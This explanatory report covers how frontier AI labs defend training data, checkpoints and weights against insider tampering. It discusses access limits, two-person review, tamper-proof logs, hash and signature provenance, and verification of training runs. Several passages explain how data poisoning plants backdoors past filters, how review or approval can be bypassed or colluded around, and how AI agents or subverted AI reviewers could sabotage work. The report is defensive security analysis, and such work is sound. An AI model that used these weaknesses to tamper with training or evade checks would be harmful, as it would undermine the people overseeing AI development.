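The best-known framework comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 protects against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. A summary by Irregular, a co-author's firm, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct attack methods. In a newsletter, RAND said labs could immediately authorise fewer people to access the weights, set up insider-threat programmes, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks.

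Some of the controls that protect model weights from theft also hinder tampering, since someone who can't reach the weights can't replace them. But someone poisoning a model needs access only to a dataset, which may be stored separately, under different permissions, months before the weights exist. A lab could guard its weights very well and still let dozens of people edit its post-training data.

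RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a successor published in July 2026, covers the methods and know-how behind AI progress. Such knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it can leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen. The report lists 44 ways of attacking it and proposes five more levels, in a framework RAND calls descriptive rather than prescriptive. Like its predecessor, the report deals with disclosure. It matters for tampering mainly because a lab's filtering methods are part of this know-how.

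Neither set of levels covers integrity. Banerjee and Aarne want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance to fill the gap.

The labs' own policies are organised around thresholds for what models can do, such as helping with biological weapons or automating AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counts twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An outsider can infer little about who may edit a dataset from the fact that a lab has such a policy. Anthropic has described its internal controls in some detail, so most of the examples below are from Anthropic.

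### The insiders Anthropic left out

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls meant to stop people from stealing model weights.

The standard covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone who neither has nor can request access to systems that process weights. A sophisticated insider has such access or can request it. The distinction depends on access rather than skill or backing, so a researcher in her first month could count as sophisticated. The standard also excludes anyone a state has compromised. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when it widened the exclusion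 in what it called a minor revision.

Because a training run is a system that processes weights, the exclusion covers most of the people who could replace a checkpoint and probably many who could alter a run. Some of the new controls still apply specifically to people who request access to weights, but Anthropic did not claim that the controls would stop them.

Anthropic left out states that target it specifically, including through its staff, arguing that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. This makes sense for theft, since a state with its own weapons programme may gain little from a stolen chatbot. But it doesn't apply to tampering, because the same state could gain a great deal from altering a model that millions of other people use to write software.

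Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that by the time models can automate AI research, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be much more able to cause a catastrophe. Labs would have to account for unauthorised changes to models and restrict everyone, including the chief executive.

However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards that one company would struggle to achieve by itself. Its own plan for that stage includes keeping central records of its AI development and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI describes the commitment as one to pursue the goals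 in a public roadmap. Anthropic says that missing those goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

In that roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to broadly harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise its weights and its training. Its goal is to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. It also thinks that models able to automate AI research could plausibly arrive as soon as early 2027, before the hardening is due to be finished.

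### Least access

Under a rule of least access, people can reach only what their job requires, and only while they need it. In its 2023 statement *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic proposed that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would get temporary access by asking a co-worker and giving a business reason. The proposal covered every system involved in developing, training and running frontier models. Under it, nobody would have standing permission to edit a live post-training dataset.

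In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for role-specific permissions, several levels of clearance, and research tools that work without direct access to weights. OpenAI also limits access by keeping its most sensitive work in separate repositories.

An illustrative calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that 200 people can change post-training data and that each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is

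1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If the lab cuts the group to 20, the chance falls to about 2%. The figure of 0.1% per person is invented, and a real attacker doesn't choose victims at random. A state that learns who the 20 are will concentrate on them, so the real benefit is smaller than calculated. However, a lab can vet and support 20 people much better than 200.

Limiting each person's access to what their job requires works best for checkpoints. The training program writes nearly all of them, so a lab can remove write permission from almost everyone without slowing anyone down. Datasets are harder to restrict, though a lab can still limit each team to its own. The rule protects the settings of training runs least, because researchers start and adjust runs all day.

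Access limits can't exclude someone whose job is to make the change. Dividing the job is the nearest thing to a solution. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting work on data filters so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. One team might handle spam, for example, while another looks for hidden messages. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and would give more power to the few people who do know the whole pipeline.

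Employees also accumulate permissions over time. The Saudi engineer at Twitter may have kept a tool from an earlier arrangement, and automatic expiry would have removed it without anyone having to remember. Expiry doesn't help if the software enforcing the limits has a flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and ran models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and nothing suggests that they altered anything. But data-labelling firms supply training examples, so their access should be limited in the same way as employees'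 access.

### Code review

Code review requires another engineer to read a change before it becomes part of the shared code. For the repositories that hold weights and security software, Anthropic introduced extra reviews of some changes in 2025, gave particular teams responsibility for critical parts, and required engineers to sign their changes digitally. Under its 2024 plans, the security team would also review changes to infrastructure.

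The settings of a training run are the easiest to review of the things an insider might change. A configuration file is short, so a reviewer can immediately see if someone has changed the dataset or the source of rewards. Reviewers can also check changes to filtering code, but they have to understand what the filter will now let through.

A dataset is much harder to review than code. Nobody will read 60,000 new conversations line by line, so the reviewer must rely on a sample and on the reason given for the addition. A checkpoint consists of numbers that a reviewer can't interpret by reading them.

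Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes, and a deliberate change can resemble one. They also see only the changes submitted for review. At xAI, somebody bypassed the review process entirely to change Grok's instructions. Most companies probably need some way to skip review in an emergency. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. A lab can make bypasses less dangerous by having each one expire and alert somebody outside the team that used it.

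A lab can measure how often its reviewers miss bad changes. For data filters, Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting examples known to be malicious and checking that the filter catches them. The same method could work for reviewers. A security team could submit changes that are wrong but harmless, count how many the reviewers approve, and withdraw them before they reach a model.

Such a test would also help interpret a recent decision at Anthropic. The company had planned to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the public document that describes how Claude should behave. *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the check was to look for egregious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. In October 2026 Anthropic said it no longer ran the check routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later re-run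 also flagged nothing.

Stopping the random check seems a reasonable way to save effort if the aim was to find carelessly produced data. The lack of findings is much weaker evidence about tampering. An insider's examples would probably be rare and look ordinary, so a check that finds nothing might be working well or might be unable to detect them. Planting known examples could have distinguished these two cases, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any. A random check may also deter people even if it never catches anyone, and that benefit disappears once staff know the check has stopped.

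### Two-person approval

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve an action before it takes effect. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Requiring a second person protects against stolen accounts as well as dishonest employees, because an intruder with one person's password still needs someone else's approval.

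At Anthropic, a second person approves an employee's temporary access to model weights, based on the reason given, but doesn't see what the employee does with them. This may be enough to deter a thief, particularly as Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. To stop tampering, the second person has to compare the old and new versions and approve the change itself.

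Banerjee and Aarne propose approvals of that kind for changes to datasets, updates to filters and the release of a model. Before a release, an independent person would confirm that the model going to customers is the approved checkpoint. A log would record who approved the model, what tests they ran and how they intended it to behave. For protecting checkpoints, the release check is the most valuable of these measures because it is the last chance to notice a swap.

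Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a second reviewer wrongly approves 5% of bad changes. An insider's single attempt then fails 95% of the time. But if he makes 20 attempts and they are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A reviewer who catches 95% of malicious changes protects well against a single attempt but poorly against an employee who keeps trying. The risk depends on how the lab responds to rejected changes. If it investigates after the first rejection, the insider has a 5% chance of getting a change through before then. If it waits until the third, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If it only sends bad changes back for correction, the insider can keep trying indefinitely.

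No lab can question every engineer whose change is rejected, because reviewers reject honest engineers' changes every day. Reviewers could flag the few rejected changes that would have altered a model's behaviour for no stated reason. Someone then has to compare the flags across all reviewers, because an insider who sends one such change to each of five colleagues will look merely careless to each of them.

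If two reviewers made unrelated mistakes, adding the second would cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds from 64% to about 5%. In practice, the reviewers have often had the same training and trust the same colleagues, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. The real chance would lie somewhere between 5% and 64%.

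Two-person approval fails if the approver is an accomplice. If each of 200 people has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are is about 1.7%, far below the 18% chance that at least one is. Both figures assume that people are compromised independently, but at Twitter one recruited employee introduced his Saudi contact to the other. It helps if the system assigns the approver at random. Someone with a single accomplice among 199 colleagues would then rarely be assigned that person, but could pick them every time if allowed to choose.

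### Logs that staff can't edit

A log lets investigators find out who changed a dataset, a setting or a checkpoint, provided that the person responsible couldn't edit the log, but it doesn't prevent the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones, and a record of every filter and transformation applied to training data. The administrators of the training cluster should not also administer the log, because they have the most power to change a model and could then erase the evidence.

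Google, Twitter and ByteDance all had useful records that nobody looked at until something else aroused suspicion. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It calls this goal "eyes on everything" and aims to meet it by 1 January 2027. One of its stated reasons is that insiders could manipulate training, which makes this the most relevant of its published goals to a lab worried about tampering.

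The plan has two weaknesses. The first is that if Claude reads the logs, the lab is relying on a model to notice that somebody has tampered with that model or its predecessor. The lab could reduce this risk by also having an older version read them, one that the suspect could not have altered. The second is that a central record of everything a lab does would be very useful to a spy. At OpenAI, Alfozan allegedly learned a good deal just by asking an internal tool questions. The people and programs that can search such a record need access limits of their own.

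Logs can also produce alerts that are rarely false. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys such as fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so anyone who does has opened it either by mistake or with bad intent. A lab could also use a dataset that no project needs as a decoy. Alerts about ordinary edits would be too numerous for an analyst to investigate, but an analyst could follow up every alert about a decoy.

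### Separating those who propose from those who approve

Two-person approval is weakest when someone approves a change as a favour to a friend on the same team who faces the same deadline. A stricter rule bars the person who proposes a change from approving it, choosing the approver, or running the system that records the approval. In the XZ Utils project, Jia Tan could do nearly all of these things alone.

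An approver from another team is less likely to be under the same pressure as the proposer, or to be recruited along with them, but may not understand the change. An infrastructure engineer asked to approve 500 new medical conversations can confirm little more than that the task exists and the number of files is right. It is probably worth having two kinds of approver for datasets, one who knows the subject and one who has no stake in the result.

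Separation of duties matters most for executives, because they can put pressure on an approver. A chief executive's job doesn't require permission to edit training data, so a lab can remove that permission without disrupting the work. The executive can still order an administrator to make the edit, so the administrator needs to be able to refuse and to know someone who will take a report of the order seriously.

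Anthropic has a process for employees to report breaches of its policy, anonymously if they prefer. They can choose among recipients, one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. If a report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect those who report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. It also gives at least 200 employees the unredacted versions of its risk reports.

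These measures make it harder for executives to act in secret, but they don't give anyone a veto. The chief executive and the policy officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do in response. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. A chief executive who wanted a model loyal to himself would risk exposure. That risk is a real deterrent if enough people know what to look for, but a weaker one if he needs help from only two or three engineers.

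### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne write that many of these measures slow work down so much that companies avoid them. Anthropic's experience with isolated networks, its most extreme option, partly supports this. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted it could move to isolated networks within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to isolate the systems that run finished models in the near future. It did not announce a similar plan for training. That is understandable, because a finished model runs in much the same way every day, while researchers constantly change how they train the next one. But isolation may therefore come last to training, where an insider could do the most lasting damage.

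Approving dataset changes should take relatively little staff time. If a team makes 40 changes a week and a second person spends 20 minutes on each, that comes to about 13 hours, or a third of one person's working week. A frontier lab can spare that time for the datasets used to train a released model, but it can't review every experiment as carefully, so the rules should tighten as a dataset or checkpoint gets closer to release. Otherwise researchers will approve each other's experiments without reading them, and will probably do the same with the changes that matter.

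Code is a bigger problem, because AI agents now write most of the labs' research code. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of the code he contributed in December 2025. Two-person approval used to guarantee that at least the author knew what was in a change. Now an engineer may skim and submit code that an agent wrote, and a colleague may approve it because of the engineer's reputation, without either of them reading it carefully.

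People can do little of this reviewing. At Anthropic they read only about one in 2,000 of the agent transcripts that monitoring programs flag. The obvious answer is to have AI review the code as well. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine changes, particularly changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to changes a colleague had approved. An AI reviewer reads every line, doesn't get tired, and can't be bribed or threatened, so for most code it may well be better than a hurried colleague.

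A second review by the same AI model adds little, because a model that overlooks a certain kind of flaw once will probably overlook it again. Two people's mistakes are more independent. If somebody has subverted the model, it might also approve the changes it should stop. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. A lab that did this would have to show its most secret code to a rival's model, unless it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. For the small amount of code that selects training data, sets rewards or moves checkpoints, it seems safer to require a person to read every line, even if an AI has read it first.

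These controls are also useful against AI agents. Anthropic recommends compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review to limit AI models' opportunities for sabotage. A rule that stops an employee from changing a dataset alone should also stop an agent, provided that the agent can't use one employee's account to propose the change and another's to approve it.

### What outsiders have been able to check

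Nearly everything the public knows about these controls comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits. It says outside experts suggested important improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls, but did not say what the improvements were. Its policy also provides for a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures work.

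METR has seen more than most outsiders, including an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic supplied with other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. It was more critical in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), where it found that this part of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. These reviews show that an outside reviewer can disagree with the company in public. But both Anthropic reports are about what a model might do, and reading a company's account of its safeguards does not test whether its staff would catch a bad dataset.

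Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can ask for a review at other times. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a newsletter commentary by thezvi, noted that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. More recently, Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get.

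Evaluators embedded in a lab could ask how many accounts can edit the next model's post-training data, what share of last month's edits a second person approved, how often someone bypassed review, and how many planted errors the reviewers caught. No lab is known to publish these numbers. A lab might reasonably withhold the exact figures from the public because they would help an attacker choose a target, but that reason doesn't apply to evaluators who already work inside the lab.

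## Data provenance and signed checkpoints

When a colleague approves a change to a dataset, the approval covers only that version. Somebody could still edit the file an hour later or train the model on a different file. To rule that out, a lab needs data provenance, a record of where each part of a dataset came from and what people and programs have done to it since. The lab also needs to check that its files still match the record, which it can do with hashes and digital signatures.

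### How a hash and a signature work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter in one training example gives a completely different one. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible hashes, so nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same hash.

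A hash alone is poor protection against an insider. If the lab keeps it in the same folder as the file, anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this with two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone else the public key. The process has four steps:

1. The signer computes the hash of the file.
2. A program combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which is a short number.
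3. The recipient computes the hash again from the file they received.
4. The recipient uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash.

If anyone has changed the file since it was signed, the signature check fails, and only someone with the private key can make a new signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show that the file's contents are sound.

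A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and the table used to split text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing the hash of every file in a manifest and signing the manifest, so that one signature covers the whole model. Programs can hash sections of very large files in parallel.

Private keys can leak, and a thief can then sign anything. One remedy is Sigstore, an open-source system that gives signers a short-lived certificate, so they have no permanent key to lose. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where signers can spot any they didn't make. A frontier lab would probably prefer a private log, since a public one could reveal how often it trains.

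### Following a dataset into a model

Suppose a lab is assembling 100,000 conversations to teach a model to write code. It buys 60,000 from a contractor, generates 30,000 with an older model, and asks its staff to write the rest.

For conversations it buys, the lab records the supplier, the delivery date and the hash of each file, ideally with the supplier's signature. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, CISA and agencies from three allied countries, recommends that buyers consider requiring formal certification that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. The certificate covers only what the supplier knows, and an employee recruited to tamper with the data will not have told his managers. The signature is more useful because it lets the lab check whether bad examples found later were already in the delivery, and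 so decide which company to investigate.

The lab records which model wrote each generated conversation, identifying the model by its checkpoint's hash. Banerjee and Aarne call this critical because a model can pass traits to another through text unrelated to those traits. It also links the records of separate models. If the lab discovers a year later that somebody had altered the model that wrote the conversations, it can list every dataset that contains the model's output and every model trained on those datasets.

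The provenance record for web text should include its address and the time it was collected. Some public datasets are only lists of addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change. According to the NSA, anyone can buy expired domains on such a list and put new content on them. In many cases, controlling enough of a dataset to poison it costs about $1,000, and for one image dataset it cost about $60. If the list includes a hash of each original item, the lab can discard any item that no longer matches its hash. This doesn't work for pages that the lab collects itself, because it has no trusted earlier version to compare them with.

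Next, programs remove duplicates and filter the conversations. Each time, the lab logs the hash of the data before and after, the exact version of the program, and the account that ran it. It can make the log hard to rewrite by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator with full control of the log could recompute them all, so someone outside the administrator's team should regularly save a copy of the latest hash.

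The data itself goes into write-once storage, where nobody can change an existing file. The NSA recommends storing each revision as a new entry, signed by the person who made it. It accepts that organisations sometimes have to delete old material. In that case a lab can at least keep the hash and a note of who deleted the file and why.

Suppose 95,000 conversations are left. Reviewers approve this version, and the lab signs its manifest. The fine-tuning configuration then identifies the dataset by its hash, because anybody could reuse a file name such as "code-final-2". Before training starts, the program recomputes the hash and stops if it differs. The NSA gives similar advice for a database that fails its certificate check, and also recommends auditing the whole database for changes. Engineers will find a stopped run annoying when the difference is a corrected typo, but an honest correction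 needs only a new version and a new approval.

When the training run ends, the training system signs the checkpoint, together with the hashes of the dataset, the configuration and the code. Ideally no employee holds the signing key. A separate machine can hold it and sign only files that an approved job has just written. The next fine-tuning run checks the signature before it continues from the checkpoint, and the engineers who prepare the release check it too. If they convert the weights to a more compact format, the lab has to log and sign the conversion as another step.

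Finally, the servers that handle customer requests compare the model with the signed version before loading it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the comparison periodically while the model is in use, preferably through a hardware-enforced channel. Otherwise, someone who controls a server could make it report the correct hash while it runs a different model.

### What the record catches

These checks would catch an employee who edits a dataset after its approval, provided that the program hashes the data it actually reads. They would also catch one who replaces a signed checkpoint with a separately trained model, because the new model's hash would be wrong even if the model passed every behavioural test. The method's main advantage is that it can detect a change without anyone having to examine it or know what it does.

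The checks don't catch bad data that reviewers approved in good faith. A recruited employee on the post-training team can submit harmful examples as ordinary work, and the lab will log, store and sign them correctly. The record still helps afterwards, because it shows who submitted the examples and which models were trained on them. It might also deter people who expect somebody to review it eventually.

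A dishonest or compromised signer also defeats the check. The altered releases of XZ Utils carried a valid signature because the attacker was a maintainer. A lab can reduce this risk by giving separate teams separate keys for datasets, checkpoints and releases. An insider who controls only the release key could still sign a swapped model, so the release check also has to require a matching signature from the training system, which the swapped model would lack.

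The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a malicious insider could tamper with a model after training ends and before the lab publishes it. If the lab signs the model only at publication, it signs the altered version. Signing as soon as training ends is therefore much more valuable to the lab, although customers see no difference.

The filters need the same protection as the data. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between replacing a filter with a worse one and tampering with a filter while colleagues are still developing it. A lab can detect a replacement by comparing hashes. If the filter was already bad when the lab approved it, the hashes will still match, but planted test examples might reveal the problem.

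### How much a filter can do

To show how accurate filters have to be, Banerjee and Aarne start from the experiment in which 250 documents planted a simple backdoor. They assume an average of 1,150 tokens per document, a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text, and a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 20 tokens for each. The training text then comes to 100 trillion tokens, and the attacker needs

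250 × 1,150 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 287 million tokens

to get enough past the filter. That is about 0.00029% of the total. With a filter that removes 99%, the attacker would need a tenth as much.

The documents in the experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, which would raise the share to 0.00042% and hardly change the estimate. The assumption that the same 250 documents would work on a model about 385 times larger than any in the experiment matters much more, and instilling a loyalty might take far more documents.

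The most doubtful assumption is that each poisoned document has the same independent 0.1% chance of getting past the filter. Documents from one attack tend to resemble each other, so a filter may remove nearly all of them if it recognises the pattern and hardly any if it doesn't. A 99.9% removal rate on known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter will work against a new one.

The share of tokens also understates the size of the attack. The attacker would have to get 250,000 documents into the data the lab collects, rather than the 250 that would be enough without a filter. A state could manage that, but the operation would be larger and leave more evidence for investigators to find.

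The estimate also assumes that the filter never removes harmless text, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. If the filter wrongly removed just 0.1% of clean text, it would discard 100 billion clean tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones, or about 350 clean tokens for each poisoned one. Losing that much clean text would barely affect the model, but anyone searching the discarded text for signs of an attack would find almost nothing but false alarms.

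The NSA calls filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor". Its guidance also suggests adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that extra clean data gives little protection.

This arithmetic hardly applies to an insider who can add text after the filter has run. He would need only the original 250 documents, or roughly one token in 350 million, and improving the filter from 99.9% to 99.9999% would make no difference to him. If he works on post-training data, his text doesn't go through the web filter at all. The lab can run a filter again immediately before it signs the final dataset, and the NSA recommends cleaning data before every training run, but an insider may know what the filter detects. Comparing the dataset with its approved version protects against him even if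 no filter would recognise his examples.

### Changes during training

The weights change at every step of training, so during a run the lab has no correct hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest keeping a snapshot of each step, with the weights before and after, the data, the random seeds and other settings. They admit this would probably create major storage problems.

An illustrative calculation shows how large these would be. Take a model with 400 billion parameters. A full save, from which training could resume, might need 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the training program uses to decide the next adjustment. One save then takes

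400 billion × 14 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

and saving all 100,000 steps of a run takes 560,000 terabytes, or 560 petabytes. Saving every thousandth step takes 0.56 petabytes, which a frontier lab could easily afford.

A SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes, so hashes of the weights at every step of a 100,000-step training run would fit into 3.2 megabytes, though computing them would slow training down. If the lab could later reproduce the weights from step 41,207, the hash would let it confirm that they matched the originals exactly. The hash wouldn't show whether the change from step 41,206 was legitimate.

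To check whether the recorded training produced a given checkpoint, the lab has to repeat some of that training. It loads the previous checkpoint, runs the next thousand steps with the recorded data and random seeds, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved at that point. If the run has 100 such intervals, each repeat takes 1% of the original computing. If an insider interfered in one interval and the lab repeats five at random, it has a 5% chance of including that one. For pre-training, that is a lot of computing for a small chance of detection. Post-training runs are often short enough to repeat in full, and the lab could do this only for the last few before a release.

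The comparison is rarely exact, because thousands of chips working together may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow as training continues. The lab has to allow a margin of difference, and an insider's change might be small enough to fit within it. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training that gives identical results each time, which would remove this margin.

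### Proving what a model was trained on

Researchers have worked on a harder version of this problem, in which the developer itself may be lying. A regulator or data owner wants to know what a model was trained on, but the developer doesn't want to reveal its secrets.

An early approach, proof-of-learning, has the developer save checkpoints during training and record which data it used between them. A verifier then checks some of these intervals by repeating the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains that checking every interval means training the model again.

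Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for evidence that takes less compute to check. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so if a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the developer says it has just used, something is wrong. They also had the developer commit in advance to the random seed that decides the order of the data, which makes it harder to invent a training history later.

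Their method caught a wide variety of attacks in experiments, but it has two weaknesses for a lab worried about insiders. It is poor at detecting small amounts of undeclared data, because the model still shows the expected effect of all the declared data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also notes that the method doesn't apply when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

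Examining only the finished model is an even weaker check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that tests can't reliably show whether a model was trained on a particular record. The paper therefore proposes that developers commit to their data before they train.

Zero-knowledge proofs would be the most rigorous solution. They let a developer prove a statement, such as "these weights came from this data", without revealing the weights or the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that proves once that committed weights came from a committed dataset, and then lets auditors ask further questions about both. The obstacle is speed. A system published in 2025 took just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

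*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents the most practical results so far. Its system adds a signed entry to a chain at every update, containing hashes of the data and fingerprints of the model's state before and after. To compute each fingerprint quickly, the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the result. An alteration that leaves this result unchanged has to change many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect by other means. The system also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change.

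The method made training a model of 2 billion parameters at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data at the levels that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but could not do so without badly damaging the model's ordinary behaviour.

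They spread the altered data evenly over the run, and this affects the result. If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated, the chance of checking at least one of k altered updates is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is about 92% for 250 altered updates but only 1% for a single one. A lab should therefore repeat a much larger share of a short fine-tuning run, where a few updates can matter, than of pre-training.

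The largest model in these tests was hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model and ran on two GPUs. A 19% delay would add 17 days to a 90-day run, which few labs would accept, though Liu and Sharma found that the overhead was lowest when training was spread over several chips. The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that an attacker can't forge this program's output, but someone who administers a training cluster would be in a good position to try.

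A lab checking its own employees has an easier task than a regulator. It already owns the data and weights, so it doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs to keep them secret from the verifier. It can also run the recording program on machines that the training team doesn't control. Distrust between organisations motivated most of this research (Liu and Sharma wanted to make scientific papers easier to verify), but labs could use parts of it internally first.

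### Standards and who uses them

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports a common format for model signatures. OpenSSF (2025) thanked contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies. The format works with Sigstore or with a company's own keys. OpenSSF recommends signing models during training and checking the signature at each later use, including when a model is used as input for another.

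The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. At the lowest, a signature shows that nobody has changed the model since a known party signed it. At the next, signatures link a model to the models it came from. At the highest, signed records describe how the developer made the model, and software can reject a model that breaks the organisation's rules. In September 2025, the main signing tool provided the basic signature, but support for signed records of the training process was still planned.

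Other standards cover parts of the record. SLSA, which comes from ordinary software, sets graded requirements for documenting how a program was built. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for listing a product's components, and both can describe where a model came from. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that such lists come without cryptographic verification, so readers have to trust whoever wrote them. Sharif proposes linking signed statements from the training data through to each answer a model gives. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard.

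NVIDIA has the most extensive model signing that is publicly known. Since March 2025 it has signed each of its own models published in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA says it signs them just before publication, which protects customers from tampering during delivery but not from an employee who altered the model earlier. OpenSSF reports that Kaggle, Google's data science platform, has built a prototype for signing models.

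Google has disclosed more about provenance and signing than any other frontier lab. Its *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024) says the company uses provenance information to protect its own AI development, building on a system that already checks the origin of software before it runs on Google's servers. In 2025 Google also argued for using signatures to protect models at each stage from training to use. Google does not say in either statement how many of its datasets and checkpoints have provenance records, or whether a failed check would stop a training run.

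No frontier lab is known to have said publicly that it signs every checkpoint during training and refuses to continue from an unsigned one. Employees of several labs help write the standards, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the Coalition for Secure AI's technical committee, but this doesn't show that the labs use the standards. The labs could have good internal systems that they don't discuss. Customers of a closed model couldn't check a signature anyway, because they never receive the weights.

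The NSA wrote its guidance on protecting AI data mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of it would also suit a frontier lab, including its advice to protect data against insiders from the moment the data arrives. But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't explain how to protect weights that change at every training step.

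Secrecy about these defences is partly justified. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some passages to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. But all full-time employees get the full version, so one recruited by an attacker could read it too. A lab should therefore choose checks that still work when the insider knows about them. Comparing a checkpoint with its signed hash meets that requirement, as long as the insider can't get at the signing key.
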